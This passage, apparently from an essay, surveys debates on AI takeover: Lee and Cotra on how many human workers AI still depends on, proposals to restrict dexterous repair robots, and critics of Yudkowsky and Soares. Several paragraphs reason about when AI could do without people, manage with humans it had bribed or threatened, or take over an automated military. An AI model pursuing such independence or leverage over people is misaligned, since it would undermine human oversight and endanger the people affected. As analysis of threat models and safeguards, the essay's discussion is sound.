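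Robots would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things such as which setting prevents a fault in one particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that the AI will learn quickly by reading and experimenting. Her first answer is more convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers they rely on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over much of the suppliers' work.

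People may remain necessary for a long time in small numbers. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire someone for the rest. Those people would have to be in many places, since a worker in Taiwan can't clear a jam in a Chilean mine. He doubts a few thousand would be enough and thinks the number could be tens of millions or more.

The number of people AI needs matters more than the date it reaches zero. If AI needs tens of millions of workers, even a small share of them could cause it serious trouble by refusing to work. Once it needs only a few hundred, it could manage with people it had bribed, threatened or won over. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain that sustains AI and track how many people it needs each year. Nobody has done this yet, so even her figure for today is a guess.

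People could also try to deliberately preserve this dependence. Readers of one of Lee's essays at Understanding AI discussed whether to ban robots dexterous enough to repair power lines and servers. One proposed a milder rule that would require a person on site to control the repair robots, with up to ten robots per operator. Another replied that inspectors would struggle to detect a hidden wireless connection but could more easily see whether a robot had capable hands. Either rule would need worldwide enforcement, and any country that broke it could gain cheaper labour.

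### Critics who grant the power

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares reject the "no hands" objection completely. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of their book, accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals could destroy humanity. The reviewer compares people's plans for containing one to small children's plans for stealing ice cream. A five-year-old who lies about what the other parent said may not realise that parents can text each other.

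The comparison shows how easily an inexperienced planner overlooks something obvious. But besides planning better, parents own the house, control the money and can pick up the child. A parent who could only talk through a locked door would be closer to Cegłowski's example of Hawking with his cat.

The reviewer doubts other steps in the argument. The reviewer thinks developers might be able to build a system that is superb at answering questions but has no long-term goals of its own. After finishing the book, the reviewer was as uncertain as before about whether developers could give a system goals that leave people alive. The reviewer also thinks current projects will probably produce AI that is superhuman in some respects but far from a general superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to show why people can't wait for clearer warnings.

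Lee's objection to the same book is almost the opposite. He agrees that developers can't make an AI reliably follow instructions or human values, and he expects AI to become very capable, but he doubts that it would gain enough power to kill everyone. His objection depends on the limits of AI's power, while the other critic's depends on uncertainty about its aims, so evidence that answered one could fail to answer the other.

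Lee accepts that people could remove these limits. In the discussion of his takeover essay, he called it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure. In a later post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well past self-sufficiency, when every country relies on an entirely automated military. She writes that AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to.

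Lee's remedy would work only if governments and companies gave up some of the advantages of automation, and kept doing so while their rivals did not. The reviewer at The Argument doubts that people would follow even a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence, and notes that many already let an AI write code and run it on their computers unsupervised. Operators of power stations and missiles are presumably more careful, but they also face pressure from competitors.
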